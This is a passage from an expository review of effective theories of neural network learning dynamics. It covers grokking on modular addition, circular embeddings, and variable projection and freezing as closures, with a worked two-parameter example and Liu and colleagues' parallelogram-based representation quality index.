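# Effective theories of how one part of a neural network learns while the rest is held fixed or summarised

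## Embeddings, decoders and delayed generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps until the function fits a set of examples. All the parameters change at once, and how each one changes depends on the current values of the others, so theorists can rarely solve the equations for the whole network. They can instead follow a single group, the retained parameters, and replace all the others, the eliminated parameters, with something much simpler. This simplified model is an effective theory of one part of the network.

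Many of the published theories describe learning in the embedding layer, the table that gives each input symbol its own vector, and most of the evidence for them comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers came to focus on embeddings and arithmetic because they found in the early 2020s that these networks can fit their training examples quickly, begin to answer new questions correctly only much later, and end up with the vectors for the numbers arranged on a circle.

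### Why no layer learns on its own

Write $\theta$ for the list of all parameters and $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how far the outputs on the training examples lie from the desired ones, for instance as a sum of squared errors. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss in the direction of each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

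$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero the steps merge into a smooth curve, the gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Theorists usually work with the flow because it is easier to analyse. Real training departs from it somewhat, since the steps have a finite size and common optimisers such as Adam rescale them parameter by parameter.

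Nothing in this procedure is secret. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a recent overview of the field, point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. They locate the obstacle in learning dynamics that are "nonlinear, coupled, and high-dimensional". The coupling already appears in a network with two layers and no nonlinearity at all, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed in detail. Its first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W_1$ and its second multiplies the result by $W_2$. Gradient flow on the squared error then gives, up to a choice of time unit,

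$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\right), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\right)W_1^{\top}.$$

The matrices $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ hold the correlations among the inputs and between inputs and targets, and they stay constant. The bracket is the remaining error. In the equation for each of the two layers, this error is multiplied by the other layer's weights.

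With single numbers in place of matrices, the equations become $da/dt = b(s-ab)$ and $db/dt = a(s-ab)$, where $s$ is the target value of the product $ab$. Take $s=1$ and $a=0.1$. Then $a$ grows at a rate of 0.099 if $b$ is also 0.1, but at 0.9, about nine times as fast, if $b$ is 1. The value of $a$ alone is therefore not enough to predict how $a$ will change.

Saxe and colleagues showed that in this small case $a^2-b^2$ never changes during training, so the starting values determine $b$ from $a$, up to sign, and one equation is enough. For full matrices, they found exact solutions only for specially aligned starting weights, though these solutions also closely approximated training from small random weights. Networks with nonlinear layers, which include nearly all networks in practical use, have no such general solution, so writing an equation for $a$ alone requires choosing something to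 replace $b$.

### Embedding layer, encoder and decoder

Many networks take symbols as input, such as words or numbers treated only as names. The embedding layer assigns each symbol $i$ a vector $\mathbf{E}_i$, which starts out random and changes during training like any other parameter. With 113 symbols and vectors of length 128, the layer has 14,464 parameters. At the start, the vector for 5 is no closer to the vector for 6 than to the vector for 90, so the network has to learn any order among the symbols from the training examples. The arrangement of the vectors at a given moment is the network's representation of its inputs.

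The encoder is the part of a network that maps inputs to internal vectors, and the decoder is the part that maps those vectors to outputs. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, used about the plainest version possible. Their toy model looks up the vectors of two symbols $a$ and $b$, adds them, and passes the sum to a small multilayer network, so that the output is $\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b)$. Here the embedding layer is the whole encoder. (The phrase "decoder-only transformer", common in writing about language models, names a type of architecture and uses the word in another sense.)

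The coupling carries over because, by the chain rule, the gradient for $\mathbf{E}_a$ is a sum over all training examples that contain $a$. Each term multiplies the output error by the derivative of the decoder at $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$, so a change in the decoder changes the direction in which the embeddings move, even if the embeddings and the data stay the same.

### Modular addition and grokking

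Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Modulo 11, the numbers run from 0 to 10 and a sum that reaches 11 starts again at 0, so $5+9=14$ becomes 3. The full addition table has 121 entries, or 66 if $5+9$ and $9+5$ count as one. Experimenters train the network on a random fraction of the table, called the training fraction, and test it on the rest. One recurring split in the literature uses modulus $p=113$ and trains on 30% of the table. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses this split, with about 3,830 training samples and 8,939 test samples.

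The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it must fill in the missing entries of a table without being told the rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared this to solving a Sudoku puzzle in *Grokking*. They used small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with roughly 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings. A table modulo 97 has at most 9,409 entries, so the networks could have memorised every training example without learning the rule.

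Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues presented it under that name at a workshop in 2021. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training entries was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

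The delay grows steeply as the training fraction shrinks. For the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set covered 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Compounded over five points, this would make the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With plentiful data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together, so the long delay occurs when the training set is only just large enough for the network to generalise.

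Weight decay matters too. In its simplest form it adds a penalty on the size of the parameters to the loss, as Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, writes it:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - 2\lambda\theta.$$

The last term pulls every parameter towards zero in proportion to its size, even when the training error is almost zero. AdamW, the optimiser in many of these experiments, applies this shrinkage directly to the parameters. Power and colleagues reported that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalise, compared with most other interventions they tried.

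It is less clear whether grokking requires weight decay. The million-step run used none. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their models generalised after around 10,000 passes through the data with weight decay, and did not grok without some form of regularisation (weight decay or a similar restraint). The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the tasks and optimiser settings differed, but a theory in which weight decay is the only cause of delayed generalisation would have to explain the million-step run.

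In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attributed the especially dramatic grokking seen on arithmetic to representation learning, the slow reorganisation of the internal vectors.

### Numbers on a circle

The first pictures of that reorganisation were of the output layer. Power and colleagues projected its weights onto a plane and found that, for some networks trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring. The structure was clearer with weight decay. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues then looked at the input embeddings of a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. A projection of the 256-dimensional vectors onto their two main axes showed no order while the network fitted only its training examples, but showed a circle when accuracy on the held-out examples became perfect.

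A circle suits modular addition because going round it once leads back to the start, as counting to $p$ does. Each number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/p$. For $p=11$, neighbouring numbers are 32.7 degrees apart, so 5 is at 163.6 degrees and 9 is at 294.5. These angles add up to 458.2 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 98.2, the angle of 3, which is $5+9$ modulo 11.

The toy model adds vectors rather than angles, but this is enough to group pairs by their answer. Two points at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a circle of radius 1 have a vector sum on the line through the centre at angle $(\alpha+\beta)/2$, and $\alpha-\beta$ affects only the sum's distance from the centre. Adding a full turn to $\alpha+\beta$ rotates the line by 180 degrees, which leaves it unchanged. All six pairs that make 3 modulo 11, including $5+9$, $6+8$ and $1+2$, therefore lie on one line, and each of the ten other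 answers has its own line. The sums for $5+9$ and $6+8$ also point in the same direction, so a decoder that responds only to direction and has learned $6+8$ will get $5+9$ right without having trained on it. If the vectors were placed at random, learning $6+8$ would not help the decoder with $5+9$.

Larger networks use more than one circle. Nanda and colleagues split the embedding matrix of their transformer into waves and found appreciable weight at only six frequencies. The later layers made significant use of five of them. At each such frequency $k$, the embeddings encode a number $a$ as the cosine and sine of $2\pi ka/113$, which places the numbers around a circle in an order that depends on $k$. The rest of the network combines these values using the identities for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta)$. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing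 the others slightly improved it. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the embeddings, because it shows that the network depends on the circles.

The two groups differ on timing. In the projections of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, the circle appears together with generalisation. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do using only the key frequencies, and found that this improved steadily well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as weight decay removed the memorised part. Perhaps the memorised part hides the circle in a plain projection. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues also saw some of the final structure in the random starting vectors when they projected these onto the axes found at the end of training. A gradual process would be easier to describe with a differential equation.

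All this made the embedding layer the obvious component to isolate. It is a small part of the network, its contents are easy to plot, and the end state on modular addition is known, so a reduced model that fails to produce a circle is clearly incomplete. Musat argues more generally that when generalisation depends on what one component learns, as it often does, that component is worth studying by itself.

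A circle in the embeddings does not determine how the later layers use it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. In some of that work, simple one-layer networks used about $p/2$ frequencies, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The rest of the network evidently influences how many circles the embeddings form, so an effective theory of the embeddings alone needs that influence as an input.

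### A term from physics

In physics, an effective theory describes behaviour within some range of conditions without tracking the underlying details. For example, constant acceleration describes a stone dropped from a tower well enough without using the law of gravitation. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida take thermodynamics as their model, because its laws described steam engines long before statistical mechanics derived those laws from the motion of molecules. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues cite the book but use the term more loosely, for a simple picture of a complicated process, much like what engineers call model reduction. Theirs is a substitute loss that contains the embeddings but no decoder. Musat applies "effective theories" to a group of approximations that isolate one component.

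Effective theories in physics tend to work best when what the theory keeps is very different in scale from what it drops, as with a boiler and a molecule. An embedding layer and a decoder don't differ in this way. In an ordinary training run they share an optimiser and a learning rate, and each responds to the other throughout. Dropping the decoder therefore needs a separate argument, or at least a comparison with real training.

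Theories of wide networks instead keep every layer and average over the many neurons within each. In the best-known version, the layers become infinitely wide, each weight barely moves during training, and the output becomes a linear function of the parameters. The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$ then governs training with squared error. It is a fixed function of pairs of inputs, computed at the starting parameters $\theta_0$. The internal vectors barely change, so a network in this limit could fit an addition table, but its embeddings would never move onto a circle. Roberts and Yaida recover representation learning by adding the first correction in one over the width, which they expect to be accurate while the ratio of depth to width is small. Simon and colleagues describe how scaling down the final layer more strongly lets even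 infinitely wide networks learn features.

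## Three ways to remove the other parameters from the equations

Write $\theta_1$ for the retained parameters, such as the embedding layer, and $\theta_2$ for the eliminated ones. Under gradient flow the retained group obeys

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} = -\nabla_{\theta_1} L_\lambda(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $L_\lambda$ is the loss with the weight-decay penalty included. To turn this into an equation in $\theta_1$ alone, a theorist needs a rule that gives the value of $\theta_2$ for each value of $\theta_1$.

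### An exact rule that nobody can write down

Musat starts from the observation that such a rule usually exists. During training, $\theta_1$ traces a curve through the space of its possible values. Suppose the curve never passes through the same point twice. Each point on it then belongs to exactly one moment of the run, and at that moment $\theta_2$ had exactly one value. There is therefore a function $\phi$ with $\theta_2=\phi(\theta_1)$, and

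$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} = -\nabla_{\theta_1} L_\lambda(\theta_1,\phi(\theta_1)).$$

The gradient here acts only on the first argument of $L_\lambda$, and the value $\phi(\theta_1)$ goes in afterwards. Nothing in this equation is approximate.

It also has no content until someone specifies $\phi$. The argument uses no fact about networks or losses, so it would let us write any changing quantity as a function of any other that never repeats a value. The function $\phi$ describes only one run. As Musat notes, it depends on the loss and the starting parameters, and in general the only way to find it is to solve the coupled equations it was meant to replace. It is also defined only on the curve the embeddings follow, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone moved them off that curve.

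The assumption that the removed parameters are a function of the retained ones can fail. In the two-number network with target $ab=1$ and light weight decay, suppose we retain $a$ and start at $a=1.5$ and $b=0.1$. The product is too small, so both numbers grow until they fit the target at about $a=1.62$ and $b=0.62$. Weight decay then slowly pulls $a$ down towards 1. When $a$ passes 1.5 again, $b$ is about 0.67 instead of 0.1, and no function of $a$ can return both values.

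With many retained parameters, a curve has far more room to avoid crossing itself. Musat supports the assumption by appeal to Brownian motion, the random path of a diffusing particle, which almost surely never crosses itself in four or more dimensions. This motivates the assumption but does not prove it for any particular training run, because a gradient flow is smooth and deterministic and follows the gradient of the loss. Near misses are also a problem, because if the curve returns close to an earlier point with a very different $\theta_2$, then $\phi$ changes abruptly over a tiny distance. Still, the assumption seems mild for an embedding layer with thousands of parameters. The hard part is finding a formula for $\phi$ that is simple enough to use and close enough to the truth. Physicists call an assumption that supplies such a formula a closure, and the published theories use three.

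### Freezing

The simplest closure holds the eliminated parameters at their starting values, $\phi(\theta_1)=\theta_2(0)$. The equation for $\theta_1$ is exact at the first instant and gets worse as $\theta_2$ moves away. To first order, the error in the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L_\lambda}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\,\bigl(\theta_2(t)-\theta_2(0)\bigr),$$

so it stays small only while $\theta_2$ has barely moved, or where the two groups hardly interact.

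In the two-number network, freezing $b$ can quickly give inaccurate results. If both numbers start at 0.1 and there is no weight decay, the initial speed of $a$ is correct. But by the time both numbers have doubled to 0.2 in the full system, $a$ has reached only 0.17 in the frozen model. The full system comes to rest at $a=b=1$. In the frozen model, only $a$ can change to reach the target, so it rises slowly towards 10.

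Freezing has a respectable theory behind it, in which the frozen part is usually the features, the quantities that the inner layers compute from the input. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2025) compares this with kernel methods, where a person designs the features beforehand and training only finds the weights that combine them. Networks in the neural tangent kernel regime behave much like this, and Barboni and colleagues note that such "lazy" training is linked to poor guarantees of generalisation. A theory of embeddings would freeze the decoder instead, but it would still need the frozen part to change little during training. That condition is hard to meet in grokking, where the decoder may have many thousands of steps in which to change before the network generalises.

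Researchers sometimes do hold one layer fixed during training. In layerwise training, which Marion and Berthier (2023) describe in *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*, the inner layer trains first with the outer layer fixed, and then the roles reverse. The frozen equation is exact for each stage, but applying its conclusions to ordinary training, where both layers change together, requires a further argument.

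### Variable projection

The next closure goes to the other extreme and lets the eliminated parameters adapt perfectly. Whatever value $\theta_1$ has, it sets $\theta_2$ to the best possible response:

$$\phi(\theta_1)=\arg\min_{\theta_2} L_\lambda(\theta_1,\theta_2), \qquad R(\theta_1)=\min_{\theta_2} L_\lambda(\theta_1,\theta_2)=L_\lambda(\theta_1,\phi(\theta_1)).$$

The function $R$ is the reduced cost. It gives the lowest loss that the network could reach with the present embeddings if the decoder were free to adjust. Under this closure $\theta_1$ follows the gradient flow of $R$, and the proof takes two lines. Differentiate $R$ with the chain rule, then use the fact that the slope in $\theta_2$ is zero at a minimum:

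$$\nabla R(\theta_1)=\nabla_{\theta_1}L_\lambda(\theta_1,\phi(\theta_1))+\left(\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\theta_1}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}L_\lambda(\theta_1,\phi(\theta_1))$$

$$\phantom{\nabla R(\theta_1)}=\nabla_{\theta_1}L_\lambda(\theta_1,\phi(\theta_1)), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{d\theta_1}{dt}=-\nabla R(\theta_1).$$

Musat proves this as a theorem for any split of the parameters, and Marion and Berthier identify the same step as a case of the envelope theorem, a standard result on how an optimal value changes with a parameter. With this choice of $\phi$, the embeddings follow the gradient flow of a function that depends only on them, so a theorist can study that function's minima without tracking the decoder. For most other choices, the equation for $\theta_1$ is not a gradient flow.

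In many networks the last layer is linear, and then the best response has a formula. If the rows of $H$ hold the internal vectors for the training examples and $Y$ holds the targets, the best output weights under squared error and weight decay are

$$\phi = (H^{\top}H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}Y,$$

which statisticians know as ridge regression. Since $H$ depends on the embeddings, so does $\phi$. From this formula Musat derives an explicit equation for a first layer.

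The method predates its use on networks. O'Leary and Rust, in *Variable Projection for Nonlinear Least Squares Problems*, trace it to a 1971 paper by Lawton and Sylvestre, who credited an unpublished 1965 manuscript by Norman Dahl. Their example is a sum of two decaying exponentials, $c_1e^{\alpha_1t}+c_2e^{\alpha_2t}$, fitted to measurements. Finding the best $c_1$ and $c_2$ for given rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ is an easy linear problem, so the search need only cover the rates. Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra published the general method in April 1973, using exact derivatives where Lawton and Sylvestre had used numerical approximations. It is called variable projection because, once the linear parameters are optimal, the remaining error is the projection of the data onto the directions orthogonal to the model functions. In *Separable nonlinear least squares* (2003), a review of thirty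 years of applications, Golub and Pereyra recall their proof that the reduced and full problems have the same stationary points. They also credit Ruhe and Wedin with extending the idea to any two sets of variables.

These authors wanted a better algorithm. They did not claim that an optimiser working on all the parameters at once would follow the reduced path, and their results suggest that it would not. On a problem about the output of a solar cell, O'Leary and Rust's program reached the right answer within 4 function evaluations, while a standard solver working on all the parameters had not converged after 100. A theory of training requires the reduced path to behave like that of the full optimiser, because the network being studied trains all its parameters at once.

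Newman, Ruthotto and colleagues (2020), in *Train Like a (Var)Pro*, applied the method to deep networks with a linear last layer. They included cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. No formula gives the best last layer for this loss, so their program has to search for it at each step. They warn that the gradient for the other layers becomes inaccurate when this search stops before reaching the optimum. The expansion used above for freezing shows why. If $\theta_2$ misses its best value by a small amount $\delta$, the loss rises only in proportion to $\delta^2$, but the gradient for $\theta_1$ changes in proportion to $\delta$. A decoder can therefore make the training loss almost optimal and still move the embeddings at the wrong speed.

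### When the best response is a fair replacement

The two-line proof requires the best response to be unique and to vary smoothly with $\theta_1$. For a linear output layer, Marion and Berthier ensure uniqueness by requiring the functions computed by the hidden neurons to be linearly independent. In O'Leary and Rust, the solution is unique when the corresponding matrix has full rank, and otherwise they choose the solution of smallest norm. In the two-layer networks of Barboni and colleagues, a penalty on the squared size of the outer weights makes the solution unique for any features.

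A decoder with several layers is harder to handle because its loss can have minima that compute different functions. As the embeddings move, a different minimum can become the lowest. The formal best response then jumps across the parameter space to that minimum, leaving a kink in $R$, whereas a real decoder would stay near the minimum it was already in. The minimum is also never strictly unique, since swapping two hidden neurons, together with their connections, leaves the decoder's outputs unchanged. This is harmless because both versions compute the same function and so produce the same gradient for the embeddings.

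The proof also takes for granted that the decoder sits at its optimum, which needs a reason of its own. Timescale separation supplies one. Let the eliminated group learn $\kappa$ times as fast as the retained one:

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt}=-\nabla_{\theta_1}L_\lambda, \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt}=-\kappa\,\nabla_{\theta_2}L_\lambda.$$

When $\kappa$ is large, $\theta_2$ settles before $\theta_1$ moves appreciably. Barboni and colleagues obtain the reduced flow by formally taking $\kappa \to \infty$. Marion and Berthier use the inverse ratio $\varepsilon=1/\kappa$ and caution that taking the limit "requires some mathematical care".

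Singular perturbation theory, which deals with equations that mix fast and slow variables, such as those for a quickly changing atmosphere above a slowly changing ocean, gives conditions under which $\theta_2$ can be replaced by its best response. *Geometric singular perturbation theory for stochastic differential equations* (Berglund and Gentz, 2002) summarises the classical results. Tikhonov's theorem, a version of which Gradshtein also proved, requires that for each fixed value of the slow variable the fast one has a stable resting point, with the rates of return to it bounded away from zero. For gradient flow this means that the loss curves upwards in every direction of $\theta_2$ at the minimum, by at least some fixed amount along the whole path. If $\theta_2$ starts near enough to its best response, it gets within a distance of order $1/\kappa$ of it in a time of order $(\log\kappa)/\kappa$,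 and from then on the reduced equation is a good approximation. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* adds that the solution stays close only as long as the resting points keep attracting it. Where a resting point disappears, the fast variable can jump to a distant region.

Fenichel's theorem, which is more geometrical, guarantees that for large enough $\kappa$ there is a surface $\theta_2=\phi(\theta_1)+O(1/\kappa)$, where $\phi$ is the best response. Solutions that start on this surface can leave it only at its edges. The version quoted in *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019) requires the surface of resting points to be compact and normally hyperbolic. For gradient flow, normal hyperbolicity again rules out flat directions in $\theta_2$. The motion on the nearby surface then converges to the reduced flow as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.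 This improves on the exact rule, which needed a separate $\phi$ for each run, because a single function now works for all runs that start close enough to the surface.

Both conditions are hard to satisfy in ordinary networks. A decoder with more parameters than it needs can change in many ways without affecting the training loss, so without weight decay the loss has flat directions and the theorems do not apply. Weight decay adds curvature of order $\lambda$ along these directions, and the decoder then settles along them in a time of order $1/(\kappa\lambda)$. But once the network has memorised its examples, weight decay also drives the embeddings, over times of order $1/\lambda$, so the two timescales differ only by the factor $\kappa$. Weakening the weight decay slows the decoder and the embeddings equally, so it does not bring the decoder closer to its best response relative to the speed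 of the embeddings.

With plain gradient descent and one learning rate, $\kappa$ is 1. Marion and Berthier note that people who adapt a trained network to a new task commonly give the last layers a higher learning rate than the first, so ratios above 1 occur in practice. In their setting, stochastic gradient descent followed the theory when the outer layer learned much faster than the inner layer, but could otherwise fail to find the best solution.

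### Summaries and fitted constants

The last closure replaces $\theta_2$ with an assumption about what the rest of the network does, or with a few numbers measured from training, instead of computing it. One example is the substitute loss of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, which contains no decoder.

*When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) removes the other parameters using fitted constants. It treats the encoder and the decoder as arbitrary smooth maps and considers two inputs whose internal vectors lie close together. Over such a short distance, a linear approximation to each map is reasonable. The slopes of these approximations replace all the weights, and the model applies gradient descent directly to them, with effective learning rates $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder. Depth, width and activation function affect the equations only through these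 two rates.

This cannot be derived from gradient descent on the real weights, and van Rossem and Saxe say it is their main modelling assumption. It also differs in form from the other two closures, because the decoder keeps a slope that evolves alongside the representation and is not a function of it. The assumption lets one set of equations describe many architectures, including networks too complicated to solve. But nobody can calculate the effective learning rates from the architecture in advance. They have to be fitted to training runs, which leaves open how much of the agreement between theory and network comes from the fit. With very large initial weights, the two internal vectors start too far apart for the straight-line approximation to hold, and the theory stops matching the network.

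### A two-parameter example

How much it matters that $\theta_2$ is only roughly at its optimum can be worked out exactly in a small case. The following is an original illustration, not a published result. Take the loss

$$L_\lambda(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+\tfrac12\lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

with very small $\lambda$. Retain $a$, eliminate $b$, and let $b$ learn $\kappa$ times as fast. Write $r=1-ab$ for the shortfall of the product. Gradient flow gives

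$$\frac{da}{dt}=br-\lambda a, \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\kappa(ar-\lambda b).$$

The pair quickly reaches $ab\approx1$, the zero-loss set, and from then on weight decay moves it slowly along this curve. Because the product hardly changes, $b\,\frac{da}{dt}+a\,\frac{db}{dt}\approx0$. Substituting the two equations and solving for the shortfall gives $r=\lambda(1+\kappa)/(\kappa a^2+b^2)$. With this value, the speed of $a$ is

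$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\lambda\kappa\,\frac{a(a^2-b^2)}{\kappa a^2+b^2}.$$

For the reduced model, hold $a$ fixed and minimise over $b$. The best response is $b=a/(a^2+\lambda)$, very nearly $1/a$, and the reduced cost is $R(a)=\tfrac12\lambda\left(a^2+\frac{1}{a^2+\lambda}\right)$. For small $\lambda$ the gradient flow of $R$ is

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\lambda\,(a-a^{-3}).$$

Both equations bring $a$ to rest at 1, or at $-1$ if it starts out negative. But dividing one speed by the other, with $b=1/a$, shows that the reduced model is too fast by the factor

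$$1+\frac{b^2}{\kappa a^2}.$$

At $a=2$ with equal learning rates this is 1.06, which is negligible, but at $a=0.5$ it is 17. The table gives the time, in units of $1/\lambda$, that $a$ takes to come within about 10% of its final value from either side.

| Change in $a$ | Full system, $\kappa=1$ | Full system, $\kappa=10$ | Full system, $\kappa=100$ | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1.1 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
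| From 0.5 to 0.909 | 1.14 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

With equal learning rates, the two full runs take the same time because exchanging $a$ and $b$ turns one run into the other. The reduced model breaks this symmetry by treating $b$ as adjusting instantly and $a$ as changing slowly.

The error at $a=0.5$ is surprisingly large given how close $b$ is to its best response. With $\lambda=0.001$, $b$ is about 2 and misses its optimum by only 0.007. This miss matters because it is of order $\lambda$, and $a$ also moves at a speed of order $\lambda$. For $b$ to stay still at its optimum, the pull from the data has to balance weight decay on $b$, which requires a shortfall of $4\lambda$. In the full system $b$ is falling, and the shortfall is only $0.47\lambda$. The shortfall also pushes $a$ up, so the reduced model pushes $a$ much too hard and reaches the correct end point too soon.

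### Four ways to test a reduced model

A reduced model can describe some features of a network's training correctly and others incorrectly, so a claim that it matches the network needs to specify which features match.

The end state of training is the easiest part to predict correctly. For models that are linear in the eliminated parameters, Golub and Pereyra's result guarantees that variable projection stops only where the full network could also stop, even if it describes the path there badly. The end state can be a harder test for a theory with fitted constants. Van Rossem and Saxe fitted the effective learning rates of each architecture to 50 runs with the same distances between the inputs and between the targets. They then compared the predicted final distance between the internal vectors with runs in which the input and target distances varied.

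The path is the sequence of states, regardless of how long each takes. The example above retains a single number, which has only one path from 2 to 1, so the reduced model cannot get the path wrong. It can do so with two independent copies of the example, one starting at $a_1=2$ and the other at $a_2=0.5$. With equal learning rates, $a_1$ reaches 1.1 at the same moment as $a_2$ reaches 0.909 under the full equations. In the reduced model, $a_2$ reaches 0.909 while $a_1$ is still at about 1.57. If these were two features of a representation, the reduced model would predict that one forms well before the other, when in fact they form together.

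Timing matters most for grokking, since the phenomenon is a delay. Fitting an overall rate can hide a timing error. If we slow the reduced model down to match the run from 2 to 1.1, it predicts $0.36/\lambda$ for the run from 0.5, less than a third of the true time. One run is therefore not enough to test a reduced model with a fitted rate. Variable projection has the further problem that it keeps the decoder optimal throughout. If the decoder can fit all the training examples, the training loss is close to zero from the start, so the model has no memorisation phase against which to measure the delay.

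Lastly, a reduced model can be tested on the boundaries between outcomes, such as the smallest training fraction at which a network generalises, or the starting values that lead to one solution rather than another. The two-number network has two equally good solutions, $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$. Suppose it starts at $a=0.5$ and $b=-2$. In the reduced model, $b$ jumps to its best response, 2, and $a$ rises to 1. In the full system with equal learning rates, the large negative $b$ pulls $a$ below zero first, and both numbers end at $-1$. For very small $\lambda$, the outcome depends on the sign of $\sqrt{\kappa}\,a+b$, so from this start the reduced model predicts the right solution only if $b$ learns more than 16 times as fast as $a$.

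## Embeddings learning addition with the decoder left out

Liu and colleagues built their substitute loss for the toy model described above, in which the output for two numbers $i$ and $j$ is $\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j)$. The architecture adds the two vectors, so the network does not have to learn that step. Most of their analysis concerns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to $p-1$, without wrapping round. The pairs $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ give the same vector sum and count as one example, so the full table has $p(p+1)/2$ entries, which is 10 for $p=4$ and 55 for $p=10$. Each answer $c$ has its own target, either a fixed random vector $\mathbf{Y}_c$ (regression) or a class label (classification), and neither kind of target encodes the numerical order of the answers.

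### Parallelograms

If the embeddings satisfy $\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9=\mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8$, a decoder that has learned $6+8=14$ also outputs 14 for $5+9$, because it receives the same input. Rearranging the equation gives $\mathbf{E}_5-\mathbf{E}_6=\mathbf{E}_8-\mathbf{E}_9$, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, possibly one flattened onto a line.

For four numbers with $i+j=m+n$, the general condition is

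$$\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j=\mathbf{E}_m+\mathbf{E}_n.$$

In practice Liu and colleagues accept a parallelogram if the two sides differ by less than a small tolerance $\delta$. Their representation quality index (RQI) is the fraction of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings actually form:

$$\mathrm{RQI}=\frac{\text{parallelograms present in the embeddings}}{\text{parallelograms consistent with addition}}.$$

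For $p=10$, the denominator of the score is 70, the number of possible parallelograms. Evenly spaced points on a line, $\mathbf{E}_k=\mathbf{a}+k\mathbf{b}$, form all of them and score 1, while random vectors almost always score 0.

The index describes the embeddings and ignores which answers the decoder has learned. Liu and colleagues predict accuracy by counting a held-out pair as correct if it forms a parallelogram with some training pair. With $p=10$ and one-dimensional embeddings, this prediction agreed well with the accuracy of trained networks. They also tried the six permutations of three objects, embedding each permutation as a $3\times3$ matrix and replacing the sum with a matrix product. There the prediction was only a lower bound on the real accuracy, so those networks must have generalised partly in some other way. The index is also too strict when the embeddings have many dimensions.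 If the vectors form a perfect line along one dimension but are random along the rest, the index is near 0, yet a decoder that ignores the random dimensions can still answer every question.

### What the decoder has to do

Parallelograms explain how a network could generalise, but training also has to produce them. Liu and colleagues derive them by assuming an ideal decoder that fits every training example exactly and is injective, meaning that two different inputs never give the same output. If the training set contains $(i,j)$ and $(m,n)$ with the same sum, the decoder must give the same output for both. Because it is injective, its two inputs, $\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j$ and $\mathbf{E}_m+\mathbf{E}_n$, must then be equal. The training pairs therefore determine which parallelograms must exist, whatever the other details of the decoder.

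The argument applies to the end of training, but it cannot apply to a network that has memorised its examples while its embeddings are still disordered. Such a network gives the right answer for both $(i,j)$ and $(m,n)$ although $\mathbf{E}_i+\mathbf{E}_j$ and $\mathbf{E}_m+\mathbf{E}_n$ are different points, so its decoder is not injective. A grokking network is in this state throughout its long delay before generalising.

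### A loss without a decoder

For the path that leads to the parallelograms, Liu and colleagues postulate that the embeddings, shifted and rescaled to a standard mean and spread, follow the gradient flow of

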